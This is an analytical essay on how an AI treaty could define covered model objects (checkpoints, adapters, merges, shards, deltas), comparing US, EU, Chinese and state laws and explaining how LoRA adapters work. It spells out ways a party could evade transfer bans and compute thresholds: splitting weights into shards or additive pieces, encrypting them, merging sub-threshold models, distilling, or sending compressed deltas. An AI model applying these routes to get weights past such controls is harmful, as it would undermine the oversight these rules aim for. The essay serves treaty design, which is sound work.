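# Adapters, merged models and weight fragments as objects of an AI treaty

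## What is a trained model made of, and why must a treaty say which part it covers?

A trained AI model consists of a very large list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the software that uses them. A training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Anyone who has the files and enough computer chips can then run the model.

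Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of an agreement led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Such an agreement could restrict who may train, hold or pass on powerful models. These restrictions can't be applied until someone decides which files count as the model. This is hard to decide because a model's abilities may depend on a small add-on file, a blend of several models, or pieces stored in different countries.

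### What is on the disk

The company Hugging Face hosts the largest public repository of models. Its guide for programmers, *Loading models*, distinguishes a model's architecture from its checkpoints. The architecture is the model's skeleton. A configuration file lists attributes such as the number of layers, and a code file defines the mathematical operations inside each layer. A program that loads only these two files gets a model with random weights, which produces nothing useful. The learned weights come in separate files, and a set of them for a given architecture is called a checkpoint. The guide warns that people use "model" to mean either the architecture or the checkpoint. This ambiguity does little harm among engineers, but it would leave a treaty's main term undefined.

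The weights take up almost all of a trained model's storage space. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. One copy on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 terabytes (trillion bytes), nearly all of it in 96 weight files of about 17 gigabytes each. The configuration file is 7 kilobytes, and the code files total about 60 kilobytes.

The natural part of a model for a treaty to cover is its weights, not its architecture, because developers freely reuse one another's architectures and their models differ mostly in their weights. For example, NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026) is a lower-precision version of an earlier Moonshot model, but its listed architecture is "DeepSeek V3", the design of a rival company's model. However, the term "the weights" still does not identify a definite object.

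One reason a treaty must say which part it covers is that training produces several versions of a model's weights. Training begins with a large pre-training run, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. Fine-tuning comes later and trains an existing model, called the base model, on additional data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* page has separate entries for four versions of what most people would call one model: a base version, two that follow instructions and one that reasons at length. Developers also save checkpoints throughout training, so a single run leaves earlier and weaker versions as well.

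Copying creates still more files, and making an exact duplicate takes no skill. One Hugging Face user put a second Kimi K2 online under another name, and the entry *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* shows that the 62 numbered weight files were copied with the configuration and code.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training. Several laws use it as their threshold, because it is easier to estimate than capability. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission gives the approximation

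C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Compute describes how someone made the weights. It is not a property that one can read off the file.

An adapter is a small, separate set of learned numbers that changes a base model's behaviour when applied to it. A merge is a model made by arithmetically combining the weights of two or more models. A shard is one of the files into which software splits a model's weights, for storage or for running on several machines. A component is a part of a model with its own function. One example is an image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Another is an expert, one of the many parallel sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of which run on each piece of input.

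### What a treaty does with its object

The covered object is what a treaty's duties apply to. A treaty can require its parties to declare these objects, limit their number, refrain from transferring them, open them to inspection or destroy them. None of these duties works well unless the parties have agreed on what counts as one object.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared activity follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared activity. Both checks require a rule about what a state must declare. If a state declares one model and an inspector finds forty checkpoints of it, nobody can tell without such a rule whether the declaration is complete or omits thirty-nine models. A numerical ceiling on models needs the same rule, because the count depends on when two files are treated as one model.

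A ban on transferring model weights must define the smallest amount it forbids. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons bars its nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and a warhead either changes hands or does not. But a sender could pass on a tenth of a model's weight files, or only the changes since the last public version. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that automating forbidden research would, under most plausible regimes, require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model, so keeping the weights from spreading is a second safeguard after control of the chips.

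Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever the rule, much of the problem of inspection is identifying which models, data and code someone used, so that inspectors can run tests on them. Testing what a model can do requires running it, so an inspector who holds only an adapter or a few shards has no working model to test.

Destruction is the hardest duty to verify. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and reports that frontier developers train with many instances of the weights on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints. Better treaty wording would not solve that problem. But if a treaty required parties to destroy "the model" without saying whether that included checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and adapters, the duty would be weak even if every party obeyed it.

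### Why weights are not like missiles

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement of this sort, partly because of its detailed technical requirements and verification methods. Its drafters had an advantage over those of an AI treaty, because a missile is a distinct object with clear physical boundaries. It is in one place at a time, leaves no copy behind when it is moved, and cannot fly if half of it is missing.

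Chips also have clear physical boundaries, and Scher and colleagues base their rules on them. The rules apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 processor. To prevent an owner from avoiding the rules by spreading a cluster over several rooms, chips count together if they share a location, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly on a task. The article on definitions explains twenty terms, including "training run" and "covered chip cluster", but not "model". That is reasonable for an agreement whose main aim is to stop new training, but it gives less help with weights that already exist.

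A model's weights can be split into several files without loss. Hugging Face's software does this automatically, and users can change the number of files by setting a maximum file size. In an example from the *Transformers documentation*, one command with a 5 GB limit saves a model as six numbered files and an index, and a second command loads the whole model again. The default limit was 10 GB in older documentation and is now 50 GB, so a 1 TB model that would once have filled about a hundred files by default now fills about twenty, with no difference in what it can do.

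Weights can also be written as sums. Suppose three weights are 5, 8 and 2. Someone can store them as two lists, (1, 3, 7) and (4, 5, −5), and add the lists to recover the originals. If the first list is random, the second looks random too, so neither file resembles a model. The same arithmetic has everyday uses. For example, a developer who has fine-tuned a model can publish only the delta, which is the difference between the new weights and the old ones.

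The owner can also rewrite the weight file. Encryption changes every byte, and the owner can undo it exactly. Quantization stores each weight less precisely and loses some detail, but the result still works, and companies such as NVIDIA publish models in that form. After any of these operations, the file would no longer match an exact fingerprint of the original, which is what software uses to detect changes.

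The European Commission acknowledges that distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantization and merging make it hard to draw a clear boundary around a model, so it interprets the word "model" broadly.

### One model and six hard cases

We can test definitions against a fictional model called Corvus. It has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up about 1 TB. Its developer used 3×10^26 FLOP to train it. The imagined treaty covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so it covers Corvus, which is over the threshold by a factor of three.

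The numbers are realistic. Kimi K2 also has a trillion parameters, and its model card, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, lists 8-bit storage, or one byte per weight. If Corvus is dense, the Commission's formula puts its training data at 3×10^26 / (6 × 10^12), or 50 trillion tokens. Two of the small models in the Commission's worked examples were trained on 36 trillion. A mixture-of-experts Corvus would use only some of its parameters on each token, so the same compute would train it on more tokens.

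Nobody disputes that the complete Corvus is covered. The difficulty starts with these:

1. **An adapter for Corvus.** The file is small and cannot run alone. It is useful only to someone who has Corvus, and for that person it may change what Corvus will do.
2. **An adapter for a public model below the threshold.** Say the public model took 5×10^25 FLOP. Anyone may download it. Training the adapter adds little, so the total stays under 10^26 however capable the pair turns out to be.
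3. **A merge of two models, each below the threshold.** If each parent took 6×10^25 FLOP, neither is covered, though together they took 1.2×10^26. The merging itself costs next to nothing: averaging two models of Corvus's size takes about two trillion operations, which is 50 trillion times less than the threshold. Under the definition that Scher and colleagues use, it is doubtful that plain averaging is a training run at all, since it optimizes nothing.
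4. **Corvus as 100 files in three states.** Each file holds 10 GB. No state has a complete model, and any of them could have one within hours of receiving the missing files over a fast connection.
5. **Half of Corvus.** The half might be every second layer, or half the experts. For scale, *Kimi K3* has 93 layers and 896 experts, of which 16 are selected for each token. Half of Corvus is 500 GB of weights that someone spent a great deal of compute to produce. What it can do, if anything, depends on the cut.
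6. **An image encoder that Corvus shares with a harmless model.** Such parts can be tiny. The encoder in Kimi K3 has 401 million parameters, about one in 7,000 of the total. The identical file may sit inside a program that sorts holiday photographs.

### Two ways for a definition to go wrong

A treaty that covers only complete sets of weights that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train would miss both adapters and the half of Corvus. In the hundred-file case, each state could truthfully report that it holds no covered model. Whether the treaty covers the merged model depends on how one adds up the parents' compute. This is under-coverage, where a dangerous object falls outside the definition. It is worse than an ordinary gap because a party can evade the rule by choosing the form in which it keeps or sends its weights.

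A drafter might respond by widening the definition to anything derived from a covered model, contained in one or able to combine with one. That would cover the adapter for Corvus and the hundred files, but also the image encoder and every photograph sorter that uses it. This is over-coverage, and a careless phrase could catch a very large number of files.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models came from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. By March 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) put the total at more than two million public models, about half of them with fewer than 200 downloads each. Modified models are also heavily used. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), supervised fine-tunes account for 21% of downloads and models with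 continued pre-training for another 16%.

Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives and gained 180 to 210 more a day during the first seven months of 2026, according to later Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. If Corvus were public and attracted derivatives at that rate, a duty to declare each one would produce between 65,000 and 77,000 declarations a year for one family. Many of these would be poor, since Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models had no descriptive document and that a derivative's document was on average about half as long as its parent's.

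A compute threshold removes most of this burden if it applies only to whole models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size, according to theCUBE Research, and those above 100 billion only about 1%. Moving the threshold, however, mostly means either missing more risky models or catching more harmless ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on a developer who trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and distils it into a marketable model below the threshold. It also cites Puri's finding that models well under current thresholds can pose significant risks, and that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business use.

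File size does not help much either. An adapter for Corvus and an adapter that teaches a small public model to write in a regional dialect are both small files of the same kind. They differ in the base model each one needs and in what the adapter and base model can do together.

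## What do current laws say about modified and partial models?

Governments have already defined powerful AI models in export rules and safety laws, and a treaty drafter would probably start from their wording. This section compares the texts by asking whether a modified version of Corvus is still the same model, whether an adapter for it counts, and whether a part of it counts.

How a law treats modified and partial models depends largely on its purpose. Export controls apply to items that cross a border, so officials must know how much of a model has to cross before anyone needs a licence. The safety laws of the European Union and California instead put duties on the company that develops a model. The company owes those duties however it divides the weights into files, so it rarely needs to determine whether part of a model counts as a model. A treaty that bans transfers, like an export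 control, would have to specify how much of a model it covers.

### The American export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the list of items that may need an export licence. It did so in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is no longer in force, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The rule's definitions are still worth reading closely because they use numbers to deal with several of the hard cases.

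The entry for weights, numbered 4E091, covers "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". The Bureau used "parameters" to mean "any value learned during training", such as weights and biases. It counted the arithmetic of pre-training and of any later training, including fine-tuning, as "operations", but not the work of collecting and curating the training data.

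A worked example in the entry shows where the 6 in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D comes from. A single layer with I inputs and O outputs has N = I × O weights. To process one data point, the program multiplies by each weight and adds the result, which takes 2N operations. It then works backwards through the layer to find how each weight should change, which takes another 4N. One data point therefore takes 6N operations, and D data points take 6ND.

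Fine-tuning adds to the total, so further training could not bring Corvus below the threshold. Fine-tuning it with 10^24 operations would raise its count to 3.01×10^26. The Bureau also dealt with weights from abroad, which US law covered if the developer had produced them with chips under US control. A note in AGORA's copy of the rule extends this to foreign items "further trained or modified" by fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques. Without the note, an owner could have rounded the weights on ordinary processors and argued that the rounded file was a product of those processors, or that the rounded numbers were no longer values "learned during training".

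Whether 4E091 covers an unfinished model depends on the compute already used to train it. A checkpoint from the first third of Corvus's training run would have taken less than 10^26 operations, so a company could have exported it without a licence under that entry, and the recipient could have continued the training.

The entry doesn't mention adapters, so any answer about them is an inference. The literal wording favours coverage. An adapter's numbers are values that a program learned during training, and they are parameters for a model that took 10^26 operations if that model is Corvus with the adapter applied. Pre-training and fine-tuning count towards one total, which supports that reading. An exporter would reply that the adapter is a separate file that took very little compute. The purpose of the control also favours the exporter, because it was meant to deny hostile states the weights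 without which the rest of a model is useless, and an adapter doesn't provide those weights to someone who lacks Corvus.

Readers also have to infer how the entry applies to parts of a model. It sets no minimum number of parameters and does not require a complete set. Corvus is above the threshold, and each of its hundred files holds about ten billion parameters, so each file would have needed a licence. Half of Corvus would have needed one too, whether or not it could run. Read literally, the entry even covers a single parameter, though it is hard to imagine anyone enforcing that. It would also cover the image encoder that Corvus shares with a photograph sorter. An exclusion for published weights limits this overreach, so the entry would cover the encoder only if it were proprietary.

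Elsewhere in the document, the Bureau let certain data-centre companies, called validated end users, import large numbers of chips on conditions. One condition barred them from training a covered model "in whole or in part" outside a list of 19 places, among them the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, or from renting out machines for such training to companies based outside those places. "In part" describes the training, so the condition would have stopped a company from doing the last third of a run in an unlisted country, but it does not make part of a model a controlled item.

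### Two allowances for fine-tuning, and a third percentage

The official text of the Diffusion Rule has two separate allowances for further training. Neither contains the figures that some accounts give, which are 10^25 operations or 10 percent.

Under Note 1 to the entry, a model built on published weights is exempt from the control unless the additional training exceeds 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever is higher. (The Bureau's introduction to the rule gives 2×10^25, but the entry is the operative text.) The reference amount appears to be the one in Note 2, which is the compute a developer would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. If so, the percentage sets the limit only once matching that model takes more than 10^26 operations.

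Suppose a public model took 9×10^25 operations and a company fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25. The total of 1.1×10^26 is over the threshold, but the company needs no licence because the exemption applies. The public model in our second hard case took only 5×10^25 operations, so an adapter for it would have needed no licence even without the exemption, because the total is below the threshold. The combined capability of the model and adapter does not affect this result.

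The other allowance, for data centres, let validated end users fine-tune a covered model outside the listed places if they used no more than 25 percent of the original model's training operations. For Corvus, that limit is 7.5×10^25 operations. Unlike a model released from control by the exemption for published weights, the fine-tuned Corvus remained a controlled item, and the company could store it only in facilities that met conditions on location, ownership and security.

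A technical note in the entry covers machine-generated training data. It applies if more than ten percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data that came from a single other model. The developer must then add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must also add the operations used to train it.

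This has a large effect on distillation. A small model trained with 2×10^25 operations, most of them on text that Corvus wrote, would by itself be well under the threshold. Under the note, its developer would have to add the 3×10^26 operations spent on Corvus, making the small model a controlled item. That would have closed the route that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, in which a developer keeps a large model private and sells a distilled one.

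The entry limited this sum. If several unpublished models supplied the data, only the one with the most training compute counted, and nobody had to count an operation twice. In the entry's example, model A helps to train models B and C, which both help to train model D, and the operations spent on A count only once in D's total. For this purpose, the Bureau also treated different checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of a model as a single model. A treaty would need a similar rule for declarations, and this one is a usable but narrow precedent. It depends on honest records, because the small model's weight file doesn't show where the training text came from.

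### The European Union: one model from pre-training onwards

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duties are heavier if the model presents what the Act calls systemic risk, which is presumed when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Corvus took 30 times that much.

The European Commission's guidelines on these terms set out how it intends to enforce the Act. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission reads "model" broadly, so that a model's lifecycle starts when the large pre-training run begins. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models".

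This means the forty checkpoints are one model if one company produced them all from a single pre-training run. A base version and the company's own fine-tuned versions of it are also one model. So are the finished Corvus and an unfinished checkpoint of it, even one from the first third of the run. The American entry would not have covered a checkpoint that early.

This reading suits a law about continuing responsibility, because one company must keep documenting a single long-lived model and assessing its risks. It would work less well for a limit on the number of models, because a developer could spend years on further training from the same pre-training run and end up with a much stronger model that still counted as the same one.

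An outside company that changes the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Corvus, a third is 10^26 FLOP, so an outsider could use as much compute to modify Corvus as our imagined treaty allows for an entire uncovered model without exceeding the Commission's threshold. The Commission concedes that few current modifications may meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

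The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because a fixed number of operations would catch routine changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones. By the 6ND formula, training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Using a fraction doesn't establish that compute tracks the importance of a change, which the Commission only says it expects. Because the underlying test is significant change, a modification that uses little compute but has a drastic effect might still count. It is doubtful that this would happen often in practice, since companies tend to follow the numerical threshold.

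The result can also depend on what the outsider knows. If the outsider cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models. Suppose a firm fine-tunes Corvus with 5×10^24 FLOP. If Corvus's developer has disclosed its compute, the firm has used less than 2 percent of that amount and has no provider's duties. If the developer has disclosed nothing and no estimate is possible, the firm is over the limit, even though the weights are identical. It then becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

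Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without handing over the weights. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model. If Corvus's developer keeps both the base model and the customer's adapter on its own servers, the adapted model may well belong to Corvus's own lifecycle. If the customer downloads Corvus and trains the same adapter itself, the one-third test applies. An adapter's status here depends on who holds it. A treaty could also use this criterion, since states already declare what they possess under other agreements.

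Whether an adapter or part of a model could itself count as a model must again be inferred from the Act's definition, which requires a model to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Neither an adapter without its base nor a single shard can perform any. Half of Corvus would qualify only if it still worked well enough. Training compute alone does not determine whether a model qualifies. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition because it can only transcribe speech. The same reasoning excludes the shared image encoder, which is the right result.

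This functional test doesn't work for the hundred files, since no single file is a model. In the EU that hardly matters, because Corvus's developer remains the provider. Under a ban on transfers, however, a sender could deliver all of Corvus in pieces that each fall outside the ban.

The EU also differs from the United States on published weights. It exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Corvus would stay covered even after its developer published its weights.

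### China's draft export list

Like the American rule, China's new export controls do not cover published weights. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. A duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list enters into force.

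According to Rong Zhihui's magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), the draft restricts a large model's "core technology" if the model meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten in capability. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state media, describes a separate control based only on training data. It applies to models of any size trained on certain sensitive national data.

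Rong applies the tests to current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion for public technology does not apply to it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has too few parameters, at 1.6 trillion, but qualifies through its ranking. Its weights are already public, so the controls have no real effect on it.

Corvus has one trillion parameters and would meet the compute test. If officials apply the same tests to a modified model, which is an inference, fine-tuning would not help an exporter avoid them, because it adds compute and leaves the number of parameters unchanged. The parameter test is easier to apply because anyone with the complete file can count the parameters, while compute has to be worked out from records. But the parameter test is also easy to evade by splitting a model, since half of a model with three trillion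 parameters has only 1.5 trillion.

The ranking test might cover an adapter for a small public model, which a test of compute alone would miss, if the two together performed well enough to enter the top ten. The EU can also cover models below its compute threshold, because the Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk based on its capabilities. But a model in tenth place drops out of a ranking when a competitor releases a better one, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Similarly, the Diffusion Rule stopped controlling a closed model once someone had published a model of equal capability. In China this is deliberate. The ministry's spokesperson, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), promised to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for a country protecting a technological lead, but less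 sense for a treaty about dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help to build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears.

The tests describe whole models. An adapter or a single shard would fall under the draft only if a model's "core technology" includes its separate pieces. That seems plausible for a shard of the original weights and less plausible for an adapter a customer trained, but both readings are inferences.

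Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to the ministry, whether supplying a model counts as an export depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad counts, but lower-risk cases, such as a company's own overseas cloud, get an automatic licence. Offering the model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count, which was also the American position.

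The ministry's explanation also makes an exception for "lightweight" installation on users' own devices. This is the closest the explanation comes to a rule on modified models, because a model of two trillion parameters has to be made much smaller before it can run on a phone. A treaty that copied the exception would need a size or capability limit to avoid exempting a slightly compressed Corvus.

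The interim registration requirement covers exports that a company began before the announcement but has not completed. A company that had already sent sixty of a model's hundred files would presumably have to register before it sent the rest. The requirement also applies to transactions, such as selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of its owner to a foreign party, so an official can look at the contract without having to decide how many files make a model. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered under the scheme, and then released models openly and licensed them abroad.

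### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, adds up compute much as entry 4E091 does. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A fine-tuned Corvus is therefore a frontier model. The person who fine-tuned it is not necessarily a "frontier developer", because that term covers only those who have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The legislature could define frontier models broadly because it limited who owes duties under the law.

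SB 53 also defines a "model weight", in the singular, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. The definition matters for incident reporting because developers must file a report if, for example, someone steals a frontier model's weights and death or injury results. The wording suggests that stealing only some of the weights could count, though this is an inference. An adapter's numbers would fit the definition once someone applied the adapter to the model, but it is less clear that they fit before then.

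The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models that a developer distilled from one of these at a cost of more than $5 million. Like the American export rule's treatment of machine-generated data, this test depends on which model the new one came from, but it uses a cost threshold instead of a calculation of inherited compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

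SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest to giving modified models their own category. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of a covered model, a lightly fine-tuned copy, and a copy combined with other software. Fine-tuning that used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model instead. The bill would have required a developer to be able to shut down both its covered models and the derivatives under its control.

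The bill gives a lightly modified model the same status as an exact copy, which would be useful in a treaty because nobody would have to measure how much a model had changed until the change was expensive. But every derivative in the bill is a copy of the model. An adapter file contains no copy of Corvus, so by inference the bill would not have covered it until someone combined it with Corvus.

The table compares the texts. "Inferred" marks an answer that follows only from the general wording.

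| Text | Modified version | Adapter alone | Part of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US entry 4E091 (2025, defunct) | Covered, because later training adds to the total; exempt if the base is public and the added training is limited | Unclear: wording favours coverage, purpose does not (inferred) | Covered, with no minimum amount (inferred) |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Same model if the provider makes the change; an outsider becomes a provider above about a third of the original compute | Not a model (inferred) | Not a model unless it can still do a wide range of tasks (inferred) |
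| China's Announcement No. 48 (2026, draft) | Covered if it meets one of the tests itself (inferred); lightweight use on devices is outside | Only if "core technology" includes it (inferred) | Only if "core technology" includes it (inferred) |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Covered, because later training adds to the total; the modifier may owe no duties | Unclear before someone applies it (inferred) | Theft of some weights may count as an incident (inferred) |
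| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Distilled models covered above $5 million | Not covered (inferred) | Not covered (inferred) |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Covered, as a derivative or as a new model | Not covered, because it is not a copy (inferred) | Unclear whether an incomplete copy is a copy (inferred) |

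## How does an adapter work, and how much capability can it carry?

None of the laws and drafts above mentions adapters. Whether that is a serious gap depends on what an adapter file contains and how much of a model's ability it can hold.

### From W to W + BA

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each layer receives a list of numbers x that represents the text so far and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves W frozen and trains a correction to add to it.

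LoRA saves space by building the correction from two thin matrices, B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number r is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If the column is (1, 2, 3) and the row is (2, 0, 1), the product has the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 3), so six stored numbers produce nine. But every row of a rank-1 correction is a multiple of the same row. A rank-16 adapter adds up sixteen such matrices, which allows more complicated corrections.

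The modified matrix is

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling constant. B usually starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter changes nothing. Training then adjusts only B and A.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A have 131,072 each, or 262,144 together, which is 0.39 percent of the original. If that ratio held throughout Corvus, the adapter would have 3.9 billion numbers and take up about 4 GB, compared with 1 TB for the model. But the ratio varies a lot. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. By contrast, *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, includes a rank-256 adapter with 0.70 billion parameters for a model with 8 billion.

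Training an adapter saves much less compute than its small file size suggests. Of the six operations per weight per token in full training, LoRA skips only the two that calculate how the weight should change, because the original weights stay frozen. Thinking Machines puts LoRA's total at slightly more than two-thirds of the compute for full fine-tuning. Training an adapter for a dense Corvus on a billion tokens would therefore take about 4×10^21 operations instead of 6×10^21. Both figures are less than a ten-thousandth of the treaty's threshold of 10^26 operations.

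There are two ways to use a trained adapter. Since (W + γBA)x equals Wx + γB(Ax), software can compute the base's output and the adapter's correction separately and then add them. This lets one server keep a single base in memory with many adapters and choose between them for each request. *Tina* (2025) trained reasoning into an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a user can switch that reasoning on or off without keeping two models. Alternatively, the owner can calculate W + γBA once and save the result as an ordinary weight file, as large and as fast as the original, in which the adapter is no longer a separate object.

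### The same change in other forms

Anyone who has the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base can store the fine-tuned model as the base plus a delta, the difference between the two sets of weights. This works regardless of how the developer trained the model. An exact delta can be as large as the model, but it often compresses well.

In *BitDelta*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) kept only the sign (plus or minus) of each number in the delta and one scaling factor per matrix. They set each factor to the average size of the changes in its matrix, then adjusted the factors to bring the compressed model's outputs close to the original's. For Llama 2-7B Chat, a chat model from Meta, the compressed version scored 20.2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 22.7 for the original. Its truthfulness score fell from 45.3 to 45.0. The method worked on models of up to 70 billion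 parameters and took roughly ten minutes for the largest. For Corvus, one bit per weight would come to 125 GB.

A delta can also be converted into a true adapter. Truncated singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, finds the matrix of a chosen rank that is closest to the delta and splits it into B and A. Results so far are mixed. When Liu and colleagues tried this on Llama 2-7B Chat, the best rank-128 version scored 17.8 on GSM8K, about halfway between the base model's 13.6 and the chat model's score. Rank 16 scored at most 7.1, worse than the base model.

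Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, had more success with Amazon's Nova models, which they had fine-tuned for single tasks. On medical exam questions, a rank-64 adapter extracted from the largest model scored 70.0 percent, against 69.4 for the fully fine-tuned version, even though the adapter kept only 41 percent of the delta, measured by the sum of squares. Fine-tuning for a single task probably changes a model in simpler ways than turning it into a general chat assistant does. The test was also lenient, because the prompts did not specify an answer format. The base model therefore scored zero, and some of what the adapter had to carry was just the format.

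Converting an adapter to a delta is easier, because it only requires multiplying B by A. The adapters in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) each take up 10.4 MiB on disk as thin matrices. Written out in full, each would take up several GiB without containing any more information.

An adapter file doesn't have to exist until someone needs it, because a hypernetwork (a neural network that outputs weights for another network) can generate it on demand. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork on nine existing adapters, and its reconstructions matched the originals on the corresponding tests. It could also compress hundreds of adapters into itself and generate new ones from a plain description of a task. The compression loses some detail, according to Sakana AI's own summary of the work, also titled *Text-to-LoRA*. *vSFT*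 (2026) notes that people can store and edit such adapters as ordinary language and turn them into LoRAs only when needed. *MoEGen* (2026) generates a new adapter for each input.

The table shows what these forms would mean for a fine-tuned Corvus. The sizes are calculations, since the experiments used smaller models.

| Form | Approximate size | What the recipient must already have | What is lost |
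|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | 1 TB | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exact delta | Up to about 1 TB | Corvus | Nothing |
| One-bit delta | 125 GB | Corvus | Usually little |
| Extracted adapter, at 0.39 percent | 4 GB | Corvus | Little for a narrow task, possibly much for a broad one |
| Written description of the task | Under 1 KB | Corvus and a hypernetwork trained for it | Depends on the task and the hypernetwork |

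A ban on transferring complete weights would therefore cover only the first row. A ban on adapter files would be just as easy to evade, because a sender could add the adapter to a public model's weights and send the result as an ordinary model.

### How much training fits in an adapter

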